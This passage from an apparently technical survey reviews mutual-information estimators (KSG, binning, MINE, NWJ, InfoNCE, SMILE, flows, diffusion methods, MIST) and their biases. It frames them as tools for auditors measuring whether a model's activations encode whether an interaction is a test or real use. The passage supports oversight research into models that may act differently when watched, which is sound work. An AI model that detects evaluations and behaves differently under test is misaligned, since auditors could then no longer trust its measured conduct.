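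Staying below the ceiling does not prevent bias. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, studied a Gaussian signal with decreasing noise, for which the true information is known. They proved that the error depends on the ratio $N/e^I$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $I$ is the true information in nats. If both grow so that this ratio stays fixed, the random scatter vanishes but the bias settles at a fixed value. Several audits of such a system would therefore agree closely with one another but all be wrong by the same amount. The ratio is 1 for 13.3 bits and 10,000 samples, and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed to keep the bias the same. In their experiments, the bias was substantial even when hardly any samples made the largest possible contribution to the estimate.

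The failure comes from the assumption of constant density. When *Y* nearly determines *X*, the samples lie along a thin line, and most of the square around each one is empty. KSG spreads the probability over the whole square and so underestimates the density. Gao and colleagues fit a rotated rectangle to the *k* neighbours, by finding the directions in which they vary most, and use its smaller volume $\bar{V}$ in place of the original volume *V*:

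$$\hat{I}_{\text{LNC}} = \hat{I}_{\text{KSG}} - \left\langle \ln\frac{\bar{V}}{V} \right\rangle.$$

A tilted rectangle can fit a few evenly scattered points more tightly by chance, so the correction applies only where $\bar{V}/V$ is below a threshold that uniform data would fall below in 0.5% of cases. On a linear relationship in five dimensions, KSG had not converged with 100,000 samples, while the corrected version converged with 100. The corrected version did worse on a five-dimensional quadratic relationship, because it assumes the relationship is linear at small scales. The number of samples does not limit how high the corrected estimate can go, so a very high value depends on that assumption and cannot be a distribution-free bound.

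Like the limit on guaranteed lower bounds, KSG's ceiling matters only for detailed situation variables.

### Many dimensions

High dimension is a problem even when the information is small. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square with sides 0.01 times as long contains one of them on average. In 500 dimensions, the corresponding cube needs sides 0.98 times as long as those of the full cube. The nearest neighbour is then almost as far away as everything else, so assuming constant density within that distance is very inaccurate.

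Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than there are neurons, which should help, though perhaps not enough. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested KSG on 500-dimensional data generated from 10 underlying dimensions, whose true mutual information was 4 bits. The estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits depending on *k*, and extrapolating to unlimited data did not recover the true value.

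KSG estimates also depend on how the variables are scaled. Stretching or bending an axis leaves mutual information unchanged, but it changes which samples are neighbours. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data*, tested KSG on 10,000 samples of strongly skewed variables that share 0.32 bits, and the estimates were far too low for every *k* they tried. When they transformed each variable separately to follow a normal distribution, which loses no information, the estimates were correct. Two auditors who scale the same activations differently could therefore report different numbers of bits.

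### Networks that compute without noise

The true mutual information between a network's input *X* and one of its layers may be useless, whereas in the cases so far it has been meaningful but hard to estimate.

This emerged from a dispute over the information bottleneck, the theory that a good network keeps the information in its input that helps to predict the label and discards the rest. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on 4,096 equally likely input patterns. They divided each neuron's output into 30 bins and computed how much information each layer had about the input and about the label. Information about the label rose quickly at first, then information about the input fell over a long second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby linked this compression to the network's ability to generalise to new data.

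Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true information could not have fallen. These networks add no noise, so the input determines every layer. Their activation functions are strictly increasing, and for almost any choice of weights, different inputs produce different activations, though the differences may be tiny. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, each layer therefore holds exactly 12 bits (8.3 nats) about the input throughout training. With a continuous input, the information is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with different bin widths, they got different curves, which approached the constant 8.3 nats as the bins narrowed.

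A binned estimate in such a network measures how closely the activations cluster relative to the bins. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 inputs from four equally common classes, whose activations form four clusters. The estimate is 0 bits if one bin covers all the activations, 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, and 9 bits if each input has its own bin. Shrinking all the activations has the same effect as widening the bins, although it leaves the true information unchanged.

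Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, five found no compression and nine had mixed results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defends the original finding. It adjusts the bins to the spread of the activations and reports more compression than with fixed bins. Adaptive bins make different activation functions easier to compare, but they still measure clustering, because the underlying quantity remains constant or infinite.

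Noise can make the quantity meaningful if the network also runs with that noise. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron of a network that recognises handwritten digits. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the network made 51 errors on the validation set, against 50 without noise, but with 0.5 it made about 2,200. Several studies reviewed in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) add noise only for the measurement. This brings back the old problem, because the result then depends on the strength of the noise as it did on the bin width.

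Another way to limit these biases is to use coarse activations. With *d* neurons and *m* possible values for each, a layer can hold at most $d\log_2 m$ bits, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses such quantised networks to compute the information exactly. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with binary neurons and measured only layers small enough for their sample sizes. Compression late in training was common, but it was not consistently associated with better generalisation. This is fairly strong evidence against the part of the original claim that links compression to generalisation, at least for small networks.

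In an audit, $I(S;R)$ is finite because *S* is discrete, and it cannot exceed $H(S)$ however finely the activations encode the prompt. But the true value may still be uninformative. If different prompts always produce different activations, the prompt can be recovered from the activations, so $I(S;R)$ equals the information about *S* in the prompt itself. It is then the same in every layer, and the same before training as after. By this measure, a randomly initialised network that preserves its input scores as high on knowledge of being tested as the most capable model. A binned or noisy estimate differs from this constant because it registers only differences above a certain size. That may well be closer to what an auditor wants, but the auditor then has to report the bin width or the noise along with the bits.

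### Checking an estimate

The most useful check is to shuffle the labels. The auditor randomly reassigns the values of *S* among the internal states, which destroys any real relationship, and computes the estimate again. Because of the bias, the result is usually above zero. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of nerve cells, repeats this 100 times and counts a cell as informative only if the estimate from the real data exceeds all 100 shuffled ones. If *S* and *R* were independent, the real pairing would be equivalent to another random shuffle, so a single test would pass by chance with probability at most 1/101.

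This test assumes nothing about the distribution of the activations and works with any estimator, so it can support the claim that $I(S;R)$ is above zero. It requires samples that are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, so labels from the same conversation should move together. If test prompts and real prompts differ in subject, the auditor can shuffle only among prompts on the same subject to see whether *R* carries information about *S* beyond the subject. A result within the shuffled range does not show that the information is zero, since the estimator may be too weak to detect it.

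The average shuffled value can be far larger than the bias, so subtracting it as a correction can remove too much. In *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, which simulates nerve cells with a known answer, the shuffled value does fall along with the bias as the sample grows. But in the earlier example of 50 bins with two samples each, if *R* determines *S*, the plug-in estimate is 1 bit, which is correct. Shuffled labels still give about 0.5 bits, so subtracting that value would lower the estimate to about 0.5 bits. Shuffling makes the sampling problem worse because it spreads each label over all of the bins, while the true relationship confines it to half of them. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* reports the same effect in simulations. In those simulations, two better corrections became accurate with about three samples per possible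 response for each value of *S*, compared with about 100 for the plug-in estimator alone.

Estimates also need error bars, but the bootstrap, the usual way to get them, fails for KSG. It resamples the data with replacement, which creates duplicates that KSG treats as very fine structure. In a test by Holmes and Nemenman with 200 samples and a true mutual information of 0.32 bits, twenty independent data sets gave 0.32 ± 0.12 bits, but bootstrapping a single data set gave 1.32 ± 0.21 bits.

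Holmes and Nemenman recommend subsampling instead. The auditor splits the data into 2, 3 and so on up to 10 non-overlapping parts, and computes the estimate on each part. The variance between parts shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so the auditor can extrapolate it to the full sample. If the average estimate drifts as the parts get smaller, by more than the scatter explains, the full-sample estimate is probably biased too. A KSG estimate at its ceiling rises by 1 bit each time the sample doubles, which makes it easy to recognise. They choose the *k* whose estimates show no drift and the least scatter, and want the estimate to be stable over about a tenfold range of sample sizes.

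With a fixed set of bins and enough samples, the plug-in estimator's bias shrinks as $1/N$, so the auditor can extrapolate to unlimited data. In the example with unrelated variables, the estimate is about 0.036 bits with 1,000 samples and 0.018 with 2,000, and a straight line through these points, plotted against $1/N$, reaches zero at $1/N = 0$. Holmes and Nemenman advise against extrapolating with KSG, because nobody knows how its bias depends on $N$ in general.

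If no *k* gives a stable estimate, the auditor can reduce the number of dimensions. Bias falls quickly as the number of dimensions decreases, and the information in the reduced state is still a lower bound on the information in the full state. The auditor should choose the reduction using separate data, because a direction that happens to split one sample into tests and real interactions will seem informative in that sample even if *S* and *R* are unrelated.

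## Neural estimators and their biases

Distances between activations give every direction equal weight, including many that have nothing to do with *S*. A neural network can learn which directions matter. Variational estimators train a network to tell matched pairs of *S* and *R* from shuffled ones, and compute the mutual information from its scores. Generative estimators model the distributions of the variables and compute the information from those models. Both kinds can handle data with hundreds of dimensions, but their errors also depend on how well the training went, which is hard to check from outside.

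### The search for the best critic

Mutual information is the divergence $D(P\|Q)$ between the joint distribution *P* of *S* and *R* and the distribution *Q* they would have if they were independent. Recorded pairs are samples from *P* and shuffled pairs are samples from *Q*, but the divergence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, $p/q$, which nobody knows. The mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan found a way to replace the ratio with a search over functions:

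$$D(P\|Q) = \sup_T \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{T}\right] \right\}.$$

The function *T*, called the critic, gives every pair a score. A good critic gives high scores to pairs typical of *P* and low scores to pairs typical of *Q*.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, include a short proof. Take any critic, multiply *Q* by $e^T$, and divide by $Z = \mathbb{E}_Q[e^T]$ so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives a new distribution *G*, and a line of algebra shows that

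$$\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \ln Z = D(P\|Q) - D(P\|G).$$

A divergence is never negative, so no critic's value can exceed the true information. The two are equal when *G* equals *P*, which happens when *T* is $\ln(p/q)$ plus any constant.

The 90/10 flag agrees with *S* in 90% of matched pairs and 50% of shuffled pairs, so the ratio $p/q$ is 1.8 for pairs that agree and 0.2 for pairs that don't. The best critic scores these pairs 0.59 and −1.61, and its value is 0.531 bits, which is correct. An overconfident critic with scores of 2 and −2 gets only 0.40 bits.

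### MINE

Belghazi and colleagues made the critic a neural network and called the method MINE. Its training loop is simple.

1. Draw a batch of matched pairs.
2. Shuffle one of the variables within the batch to get unmatched pairs.
3. Average the critic's scores on the matched pairs, and subtract the logarithm of the average of $e^T$ on the unmatched pairs.
4. Adjust the network's weights to increase this value, and repeat until it stops rising.

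The gradient in step 4 has the average of $e^T$ in its denominator. A small batch gives a poor estimate of this average, which biases the gradient, so MINE uses a moving average over recent batches. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) applies MINE to the memory of trained agents.

The Donsker-Varadhan value is a lower bound only if the auditor knows the two averages exactly. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that a value computed from samples is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, and because it is subtracted, the estimate tends to be too high for a given critic. An imperfect critic makes the estimate too low, and the auditor can't separate the two errors.

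Overfitting is a more serious problem in an audit with limited data. Suppose *R* contains no information about *S*, but the critic is large enough to memorise which label went with each recorded state. The critic then gives a high score *F* to every recorded pair and a very low score to the same state with the other label. If half of all interactions are tests, shuffling restores the original label about half of the time, so the second term is $F - \ln 2$. The estimate is therefore $\ln 2$ nats, or exactly 1 bit, when the true value is 0. To avoid this, the auditor should train the critic on some interactions and evaluate it on others. Poole and colleagues used unlimited fresh data in their experiments and acknowledge that the experiments do not cover overfitting.

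Belghazi and colleagues also claimed to prove that if the critic's scores stay between −*M* and *M*, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with *M*. This conflicts with the logarithmic ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds, and McAllester and Stratos found the mistake. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. The number of samples it requires is proportional to the square of the variable's range, and the proof uses the range of *T* where it needs the range of $e^T$. For scores between −10 and 10, the range of *T* is 20 and the range of $e^T$ is about 22,000, so the inequality requires about a million times as many samples. The number of samples needed actually grows exponentially with *M*, and *M* must be at least half the information in nats for the estimate to reach the true value.

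### NWJ and the problem of rare pairs

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, had already worked with a related formula, which later papers call NWJ after them:

$$D(P\|Q) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{T-1}\right].$$

This bound follows from the Donsker-Varadhan formula because $\ln x$ is never greater than $x/e$. The original method solved a convex optimisation problem, which later work replaced with a neural network. The training loop is the same as for MINE, with this expression in step 3. Because the expression has no logarithm, sampling doesn't bias it, so with a fixed critic and fresh data the average estimate is a true lower bound.

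In exchange, the critic has to get the overall level of its scores right, because adding a constant to every score changes the NWJ value, though not the Donsker-Varadhan value. For the overconfident critic for the flag, with scores of 2 and −2, the NWJ formula gives 0.31 bits, but it gives −1.68 bits if we add 1 to both scores. Poole and colleagues found that the exponential in this formula can make training on it unstable. They got better results by training the critic as an ordinary classifier of matched and shuffled pairs and using the NWJ formula only to compute the final estimate.

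Both methods can have a huge variance even with a perfect critic. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that if the true information is *I* nats and the estimate uses *n* shuffled pairs, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\hat{I}_{\text{NWJ}}\right] \ge \frac{e^{I}-1}{n}.$$

The same expression holds for MINE in the limit of large *n*. The proof for NWJ starts from its second term, which with the perfect critic is the average of the ratio $r = p/q$ over shuffled pairs. The average of *r* under *Q* is 1, so the variance of *r* under *Q* is $\mathbb{E}_Q[r^2] - 1$. This equals $\mathbb{E}_P[r] - 1$, because weighting *Q* by *r* gives *P*. The average of $\ln r$ under *P* is the mutual information $I$, and the average of *r* under *P* is at least the exponential of that, so the variance is at least $e^I - 1$.

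With *n* = 128 shuffled pairs and a true value of 10 nats, the estimate's standard deviation is at least 13 nats. Reducing it to 0.1 nats would take at least 2.2 million pairs. With a true value of 1 bit, the minimum standard deviation for 128 pairs is only 0.09 nats, or 0.13 bits.

Suppose *X* takes 22,026 equally likely values and *Y* is a copy of it, so they share 10 nats. A shuffled pair matches once in 22,026 times. In 99.4% of batches of 128 shuffled pairs, none match, and NWJ with the perfect critic gives 11 nats. In nearly all the other batches, one pair matches and the estimate is −161 nats. The average over all batches is exactly 10, the true value, but an auditor who ran the method a few times would almost certainly get 11 every time and think it very reliable. MINE with the perfect critic would usually have to take the logarithm of zero. McAllester and Stratos found that MINE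 and NWJ often broke down numerically when the information was large.

### InfoNCE

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE, which gives much steadier estimates. The critic solves a multiple-choice problem. From a batch of *K* matched pairs, it takes one $x_i$ and has to pick out its partner from all *K* candidates $y_1, \ldots, y_K$. The estimate is

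$$\hat{I}_{\text{NCE}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{T(x_i,y_j)}}.$$

Each training step draws a batch, scores every combination of $x_i$ and $y_j$, and adjusts the critic to increase this value. The original derivation showing that the value is a lower bound relied on an approximation, but Poole and colleagues later proved the bound without it.

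The true partner's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction can never exceed *K*. The InfoNCE estimate therefore cannot exceed $\ln K$ nats, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128, even if the true value is 100 bits. Raising this limit by one bit requires doubling the batch. The cap on the fraction also keeps the variance small, because no single pair can influence the estimate much.

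Many users assume that InfoNCE is accurate as long as the information is below the cap. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that it falls short for every finite *K*. Suppose *X* takes four equally likely values and *Y* copies it, so they share 2 bits. With a batch of 4, the cap is also 2 bits, but a perfect critic averages only 1.32 bits, because other candidates often have the same value as the true partner. With a batch of 64 it averages 1.97. (Ryu and colleagues also give a formula for the highest value InfoNCE can reach, which comes to 1.19 bits for the batch of 4. The example exceeds this, so the formula seems to be wrong, but the estimate does always fall short.)

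They also propose a fix called InfoNCE-anchor. InfoNCE compares candidates only with each other, so the critic learns the ratio $p/q$ only up to an unknown factor, which can differ for each question. InfoNCE-anchor adds the option that none of the candidates is the partner. To predict this accurately, the critic has to learn the ratio itself. The estimate is then the average of $\ln r$ over matched pairs, where $r$ is the learned ratio. This removes the cap, but the estimate is no longer a lower bound, since a critic that overstates the ratio makes it too high.

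Poole and colleagues propose a different compromise, a family of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The estimate is capped at $\ln(K/\alpha)$ nats, where $K$ is the batch size. With a batch of 64, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 raises the cap from 6 bits to 12.6, but it also raises the variance. None of the bounds they tested had both low bias and low variance when the information was large and the batch was small.

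The amount of computation depends on the critic's design. A joint critic takes both variables as a single input, so scoring every pair in a batch of 128 requires 16,384 passes through the network. A separable critic processes each value of each variable once and multiplies the results, which takes 256 passes. Poole and colleagues found that separable critics generally did worse with NWJ, and that the choice mattered less with InfoNCE.

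### Simpler bounds for audits

If *S* is just test or real use, an auditor can avoid most of these problems. The rare pairs cause trouble only because the methods estimate $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^T]$ by shuffling. With two possible values of *S* and known base rates, the auditor can compute this average exactly for each internal state, by adding two terms. The critic then becomes a classifier that gives a probability $q(s|r)$ for each value of *S*, and the bound is

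$$I(S;R) \ge H(S) + \mathbb{E}_P[\ln q(S|R)].$$

Barber and Agakov proposed this bound in 2003, and Poole and colleagues derive the others from it. When $H(S)$ is known, it is the same calculation as the certificate from average logarithmic loss, and an auditor can limit its sampling error. It seems the better choice whenever *S* has few values. MINE and similar estimators are more useful when *S* is something like an image or the full state of an environment, whose entropy nobody knows.

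Poole and colleagues also describe an upper bound, which is unusual. It requires knowing the exact distribution of *R* for each input *x*. Engineers would know it if they deliberately added noise of known strength to a signal inside the system. For any distribution *q* that the auditor chooses,

$$I(X;R) \le \mathbb{E}_X\!\left[D\big(p(r|X)\,\|\,q(r)\big)\right].$$

*R* depends on *S* only through the input *X*, so this is also an upper bound on $I(S;R)$. The bound relies on knowing how the noise works, so it does not contradict the result that samples alone cannot certify ignorance.

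The bound covers everything *R* contains about the input, including what the system needs for its task. If engineers add Gaussian noise of power *B* to a single number carrying a signal of average power *A*, the bound is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + A/B)$ bits. Getting it below the 0.005 bits that are enough for harm in 1% of real interactions would require noise with about 144 times the signal's power, and hardly anything useful would get through. The bound might still help with a narrow channel that has little to transmit.

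### Clipping, and three tests of consistency

To reduce the variance of MINE, Song and Ermon limit the influence of any single shuffled pair. Their estimator, SMILE, trains the critic as a classifier of matched and shuffled pairs and then computes

$$\hat{I}_{\text{SMILE}} = \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\mathrm{clip}\!\left(e^{T}, e^{-\tau}, e^{\tau}\right)\right],$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range from $e^{-\tau}$ to $e^{\tau}$ with the nearest end of the range. For $\tau = 1$ the clipped values lie between 0.37 and 2.72, so the average of 128 of them has a standard deviation of at most 0.10, however large the information is.

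Clipping can bias the estimate upward or downward. For the variable with 22,026 values and its copy, SMILE with a perfect critic and $\tau = 1$ gives 11 nats in almost every batch, which is far steadier than NWJ but 1 nat too high. For the flag, the same setting gives 0.41 bits instead of 0.53, because clipping raises the ratio for disagreeing pairs from 0.2 to 0.37. With $\tau = 5$, none of the flag's ratios are clipped, and the estimate is correct. The right $\tau$ therefore depends on what the auditor is measuring. In Song and Ermon's simulations, a smaller $\tau$ always reduced the variance, but its effect on the bias changed with the data and the critic.

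Song and Ermon also proposed three tests that don't require knowing the true information:

- **Independence.** The estimate should be zero for independent variables.
- **Data processing.** Adding a processed copy of a variable should not change the estimate, and replacing the variable with the processed copy should not increase it.
- **Additivity.** Two independent copies of the problem, taken together, should give twice the estimate for one.

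The tests used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. *X* was an image and *Y* was its top rows. The data-processing test used the same image twice for *X* and added to *Y* a copy with fewer rows. The additivity test paired two unrelated images with the top rows of both. The generative estimator in the comparison used variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data.

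| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on MNIST | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Generative | Failed | Failed on CIFAR-10 | Passed |

The variational estimators passed the additivity test only when *Y* contained very few rows. With more rows, the estimate for two images was about the same as for one, perhaps because the training objective had saturated. The generative estimator did well when there was a lot of information and badly when there was little.

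An auditor could run the same tests on a real system. For example, joining pairs of unrelated interactions should double the estimated bits about their two labels. An accurate estimator must pass all three tests, but an estimator that always reported twice the true information would pass them too.

### Modelling the distributions

McAllester and Stratos's difference-of-entropies estimator trains one model to predict *X* by itself and another to predict *X* from *Y*. Each model's average logarithmic loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, $H(X)$ or $H(X|Y)$, and ordinary samples are enough to measure it accurately. The estimate is the first loss minus the second. To reach large values, the method gives up any guarantee that the estimate is an upper or lower bound on the mutual information. The estimate is too high if the first loss exceeds $H(X)$ by more than the second exceeds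 $H(X|Y)$, and too low if the reverse is true.

They tried it on the pair of 128-dimensional normal vectors from the earlier example, which share 106.3 nats (153 bits). After 3,000 training steps of 128 samples each, the difference-of-entropies estimate was 104.2 nats, while InfoNCE stayed at its cap of 4.85 nats. Without assumptions, no method could certify more than 31 nats from that many samples. The difference-of-entropies estimator did about equally well with the correct Gaussian form and with a slightly wrong one, but even the wrong form was close to the truth, and they tuned every method's settings using the known answer.

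On real text, the method estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. Shuffled pairs, which should have given zero, gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of that size is small next to 120 bits, but it could exceed the quantity being measured if *S* has only 1 bit of entropy and the auditor models text or activations with and without knowledge of *S*. The auditor should model *S* instead, because its entropy is known and only one term then needs a model. The result is again the Barber-Agakov bound.

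Separately trained models can also be inconsistent with each other. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that a model of the joint distribution implies a distribution for *X* alone, which usually differs from the separately trained model of *X*. This mismatch can bias the estimate considerably. Using a single network for all the distributions reduces the problem, but without a formal guarantee.

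Normalizing flows offer another way around it. A flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function, so it can reshape a variable's distribution without losing information. One flow transforms *X* and another transforms *Y*, until each has a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. If the two transformed variables are also jointly Gaussian, their covariance matrices give the mutual information directly:

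$$I(X;Y) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_X \det\Sigma_Y}{\det\Sigma_{XY}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the transformed variables, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is their joint covariance matrix. Foresti and colleagues report that flow-based estimators do well even with many dimensions and a lot of information, but warn that the form assumed for the joint distribution limits their use on real data.

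For example, let *X* be a standard normal variable, and let *Y* be *X* or −*X* depending on a coin toss. Both variables are already normal, so flows that only aim to make each one normal would leave them unchanged. Their correlation is zero, so the Gaussian formula gives zero information. But *Y* reveals the absolute value of *X* exactly, which is an infinite amount of information. Some versions replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several. If the model's joint and separate distributions are consistent, the error is at most the divergence of the true joint distribution from the model. But to use this bound, the auditor would have to estimate the divergence, which is as hard as the original problem.

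### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data. Training adds increasing amounts of noise to each example, and a network learns which way to move a noisy point to make it more probable. This direction is the gradient of the log density, known as the score function.

Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, use the fact that information about *R* makes it easier to remove noise from *R*. In one version of their method, an auditor would train a network to find the score $u_t(r)$ without knowing *S*, and the score $u_t(r|s)$ when given *S*. The estimate adds up the squared differences between the two over all noise levels:

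$$I(S;R) \approx \int_0^{\mathcal{T}} \frac{g_t^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left\| u_t(R_t|S) - u_t(R_t) \right\|^2 dt.$$

$R_t$ is the internal state after noise has been added for a time *t*, and $g_t$ is the strength of the noise at that time. If *S* is independent of *R*, knowing *S* does not change the best direction, so the difference is zero.

The formula omits the information that remains at the final time $\mathcal{T}$, which makes the estimate slightly too low, but this information is negligible under typical noise schedules. Errors in the networks can make the estimate too high or too low. Errors that the two scores share cancel out, so the estimate can be good even when each score is rather poor. The estimate is not a guaranteed upper or lower bound, so the limit on guaranteed lower bounds does not apply to it. Franzese and colleagues report that their method passes all of Song and Ermon's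 consistency tests.

When the true information is zero, the errors can only raise the estimate, because a squared difference cannot be negative. Any disagreement between the two networks then looks like knowledge of *S*. An auditor looking for a few thousandths of a bit should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including training, with shuffled labels.

Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *InfoBridge*, get rid of the remainder. They connect each $x_0$ to its partner $x_1$ by a random path that takes one unit of time, and do the same for shuffled pairs. A network sees the starting point, the current position $x_t$ and the time, and predicts the average velocity still needed to arrive, $(x_1 - x_t)/(1-t)$. An extra input tells it whether the path belongs to a matched or a shuffled pair. The information is

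$$I(X_0;X_1) = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left\| v_{\text{matched}} - v_{\text{shuffled}} \right\|^2 dt,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the strength of the randomness in the paths, the two *v* are the predicted velocities, and the average is over matched paths. If the variables are independent, the starting point says nothing about the destination beyond what is true of shuffled pairs, and the two predictions agree. Kholkin and colleagues call the estimator unbiased. This is true of the formula with perfect predictions, but a trained network still makes errors, and these also push the estimate up when the true value is zero.

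### A network trained to give the answer

All the methods so far train at least one new network for every pair of variables. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) train a single network once, which then takes a whole data set as input and estimates its mutual information. They created 625,000 synthetic data sets with known mutual information by applying invertible transformations to 16 families of simple distributions. Each data set had between 10 and 500 samples and between 2 and 32 dimensions. They trained the network to minimise the squared error of its estimates, and a second version to predict quantiles, which provide an error range without resampling.

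In the MIST paper's tests, the estimator needed about half as many samples as the next best one to give reliable results, and it was orders of magnitude faster than other neural methods. This would suit an audit that covers many layers but has few labelled interactions, though the auditor would first need to reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

Gritsai and colleagues acknowledge that they give up theoretical guarantees for speed and flexibility. A perfectly trained network of this kind would output the true information averaged over all the training distributions that could have produced the data. This average is the best answer if the auditor's distribution is, in effect, another random draw from the same collection, but there is no particular reason to expect that of a language model's activations. The error ranges rely on the same assumption. Gritsai and colleagues also provide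 a check for data far from anything in training, though it cannot detect every mismatch.

The impossibility results still apply to MIST, which has to give the same answer for an ignorant system as for one with a secret list of states. That answer depends on how often each kind of system appeared in training. With 500 samples, no method can certify more than about 25 bits, but MIST's training data included values up to 40. When MIST reports a value above that limit, it is relying on what it learned about synthetic distributions.

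### Objectives, errors and costs

| Method | Training objective | Direction of bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | Maximise the Donsker-Varadhan value | Low with a weak critic, high with few shuffled pairs or overfitting; large variance at high information | One critic for each pair of variables |
| NWJ | Maximise a looser bound without the logarithm | Low on average with fresh data; large variance at high information | Same as MINE |
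| InfoNCE | Pick the true partner out of *K* | Low with fresh data, and never above $\ln K$; small variance | Up to $K^2$ passes per batch |
| InfoNCE-anchor | The same, with "none of these" as an option | Either way | Similar to InfoNCE |
| SMILE | Classify matched and shuffled pairs, then clip | Either way, depending on $\tau$ | Same as MINE |
| Barber-Agakov, with known $H(S)$ | Predict *S* from *R* | Low with fresh data | One classifier |
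| Difference of entropies | Predict *X* with and without *Y* | Either way, and can be negative | Two generative models |
| Normalizing flows | Transform each variable to a simple distribution | Either way, depending on the assumed joint form | Two invertible networks |
| MINDE | Remove noise with and without the other variable | Either way; high when the truth is zero | Expensive: a diffusion model for each pair of variables |
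| InfoBridge | Predict paths between matched and shuffled pairs | Either way; high when the truth is zero | Similar to MINDE |
| MIST | Predict known values on synthetic data | Towards values typical of the training data | Expensive to train once, then very cheap |

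## Tests of estimators on data with a known answer

An estimator's objective shows at best whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate mutual information. Researchers measure how large the errors are by running the estimator on data whose mutual information they already know.

### How to build the data

The simplest data with a known answer are two normal variables with correlation $\rho$, whose mutual information is $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats. A correlation of 0.75 gives 0.41 nats. This test is easy, because a method that measures only correlation will pass it. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) builds harder tests by transforming the same variables. Reversible transformations of either variable leave mutual information unchanged, so one can stretch the tails of *X*, or roll *Y* up into a spiral in a space with more dimensions, and the answer is still 0.41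 nats.

The suite of forty tasks in *Beyond Normal* (Czyż et al., 2023) is the starting point for most later work. The paper tests nine estimators on 10,000 samples of each task and concludes that tests on normally distributed data alone overstate how well estimators work. In some tasks, only two pairs of coordinates are related, each with a correlation of 0.8, and the rest are noise. The true mutual information is 1.02 nats however many noise coordinates there are. The KSG estimate fell from about 70% of this value with five coordinates in each variable to 10% with 25, while the neural estimates were stable. A model's activations probably resemble these sparse tasks more than the easy ones, since most neurons should have little to do with *S*.

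Maps of this kind change the shape of each variable but keep the simple dependence between the variables that the data started with. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee (2024) use real images instead. They toss a coin to choose between the digits 0 and 1, then take two different photographs of that handwritten digit as *X* and *Y*. The photographs have only the digit in common, so they share exactly 1 bit, provided that each digit is legible without error. If *X* and *Y* are each a grid of four such photographs, with a separate coin toss for each position, they share 4 bits. To get a fraction of a bit, Lee and Rhee flip the coin's result with probability $\beta$ before choosing *Y*, which leaves $1-H(\beta)$ bits, where $H(\beta)$ is the entropy of the flip. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is 0.531 bits, the same as for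 the 90/10 flag.

Lee and Rhee also paired images in this way and estimated the information from different layers of an image-recognition network. The estimates were accurate for the upper layers but could be badly wrong for the lower ones, even though the true value is the same for all layers. The network computes its upper layers from its lower ones, so if the class can be read from the upper layers, the lower layers must contain it too.

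### Seven estimators compared

Foresti and colleagues combine both constructions in a much larger benchmark. They compare KSG and another nearest-neighbour method, WKL, with the variational estimators MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE and two versions of the diffusion-based MINDE. MINDE-C models one variable both alone and given the other, and MINDE-J models the two together. The true values range from 0 to 10 nats.

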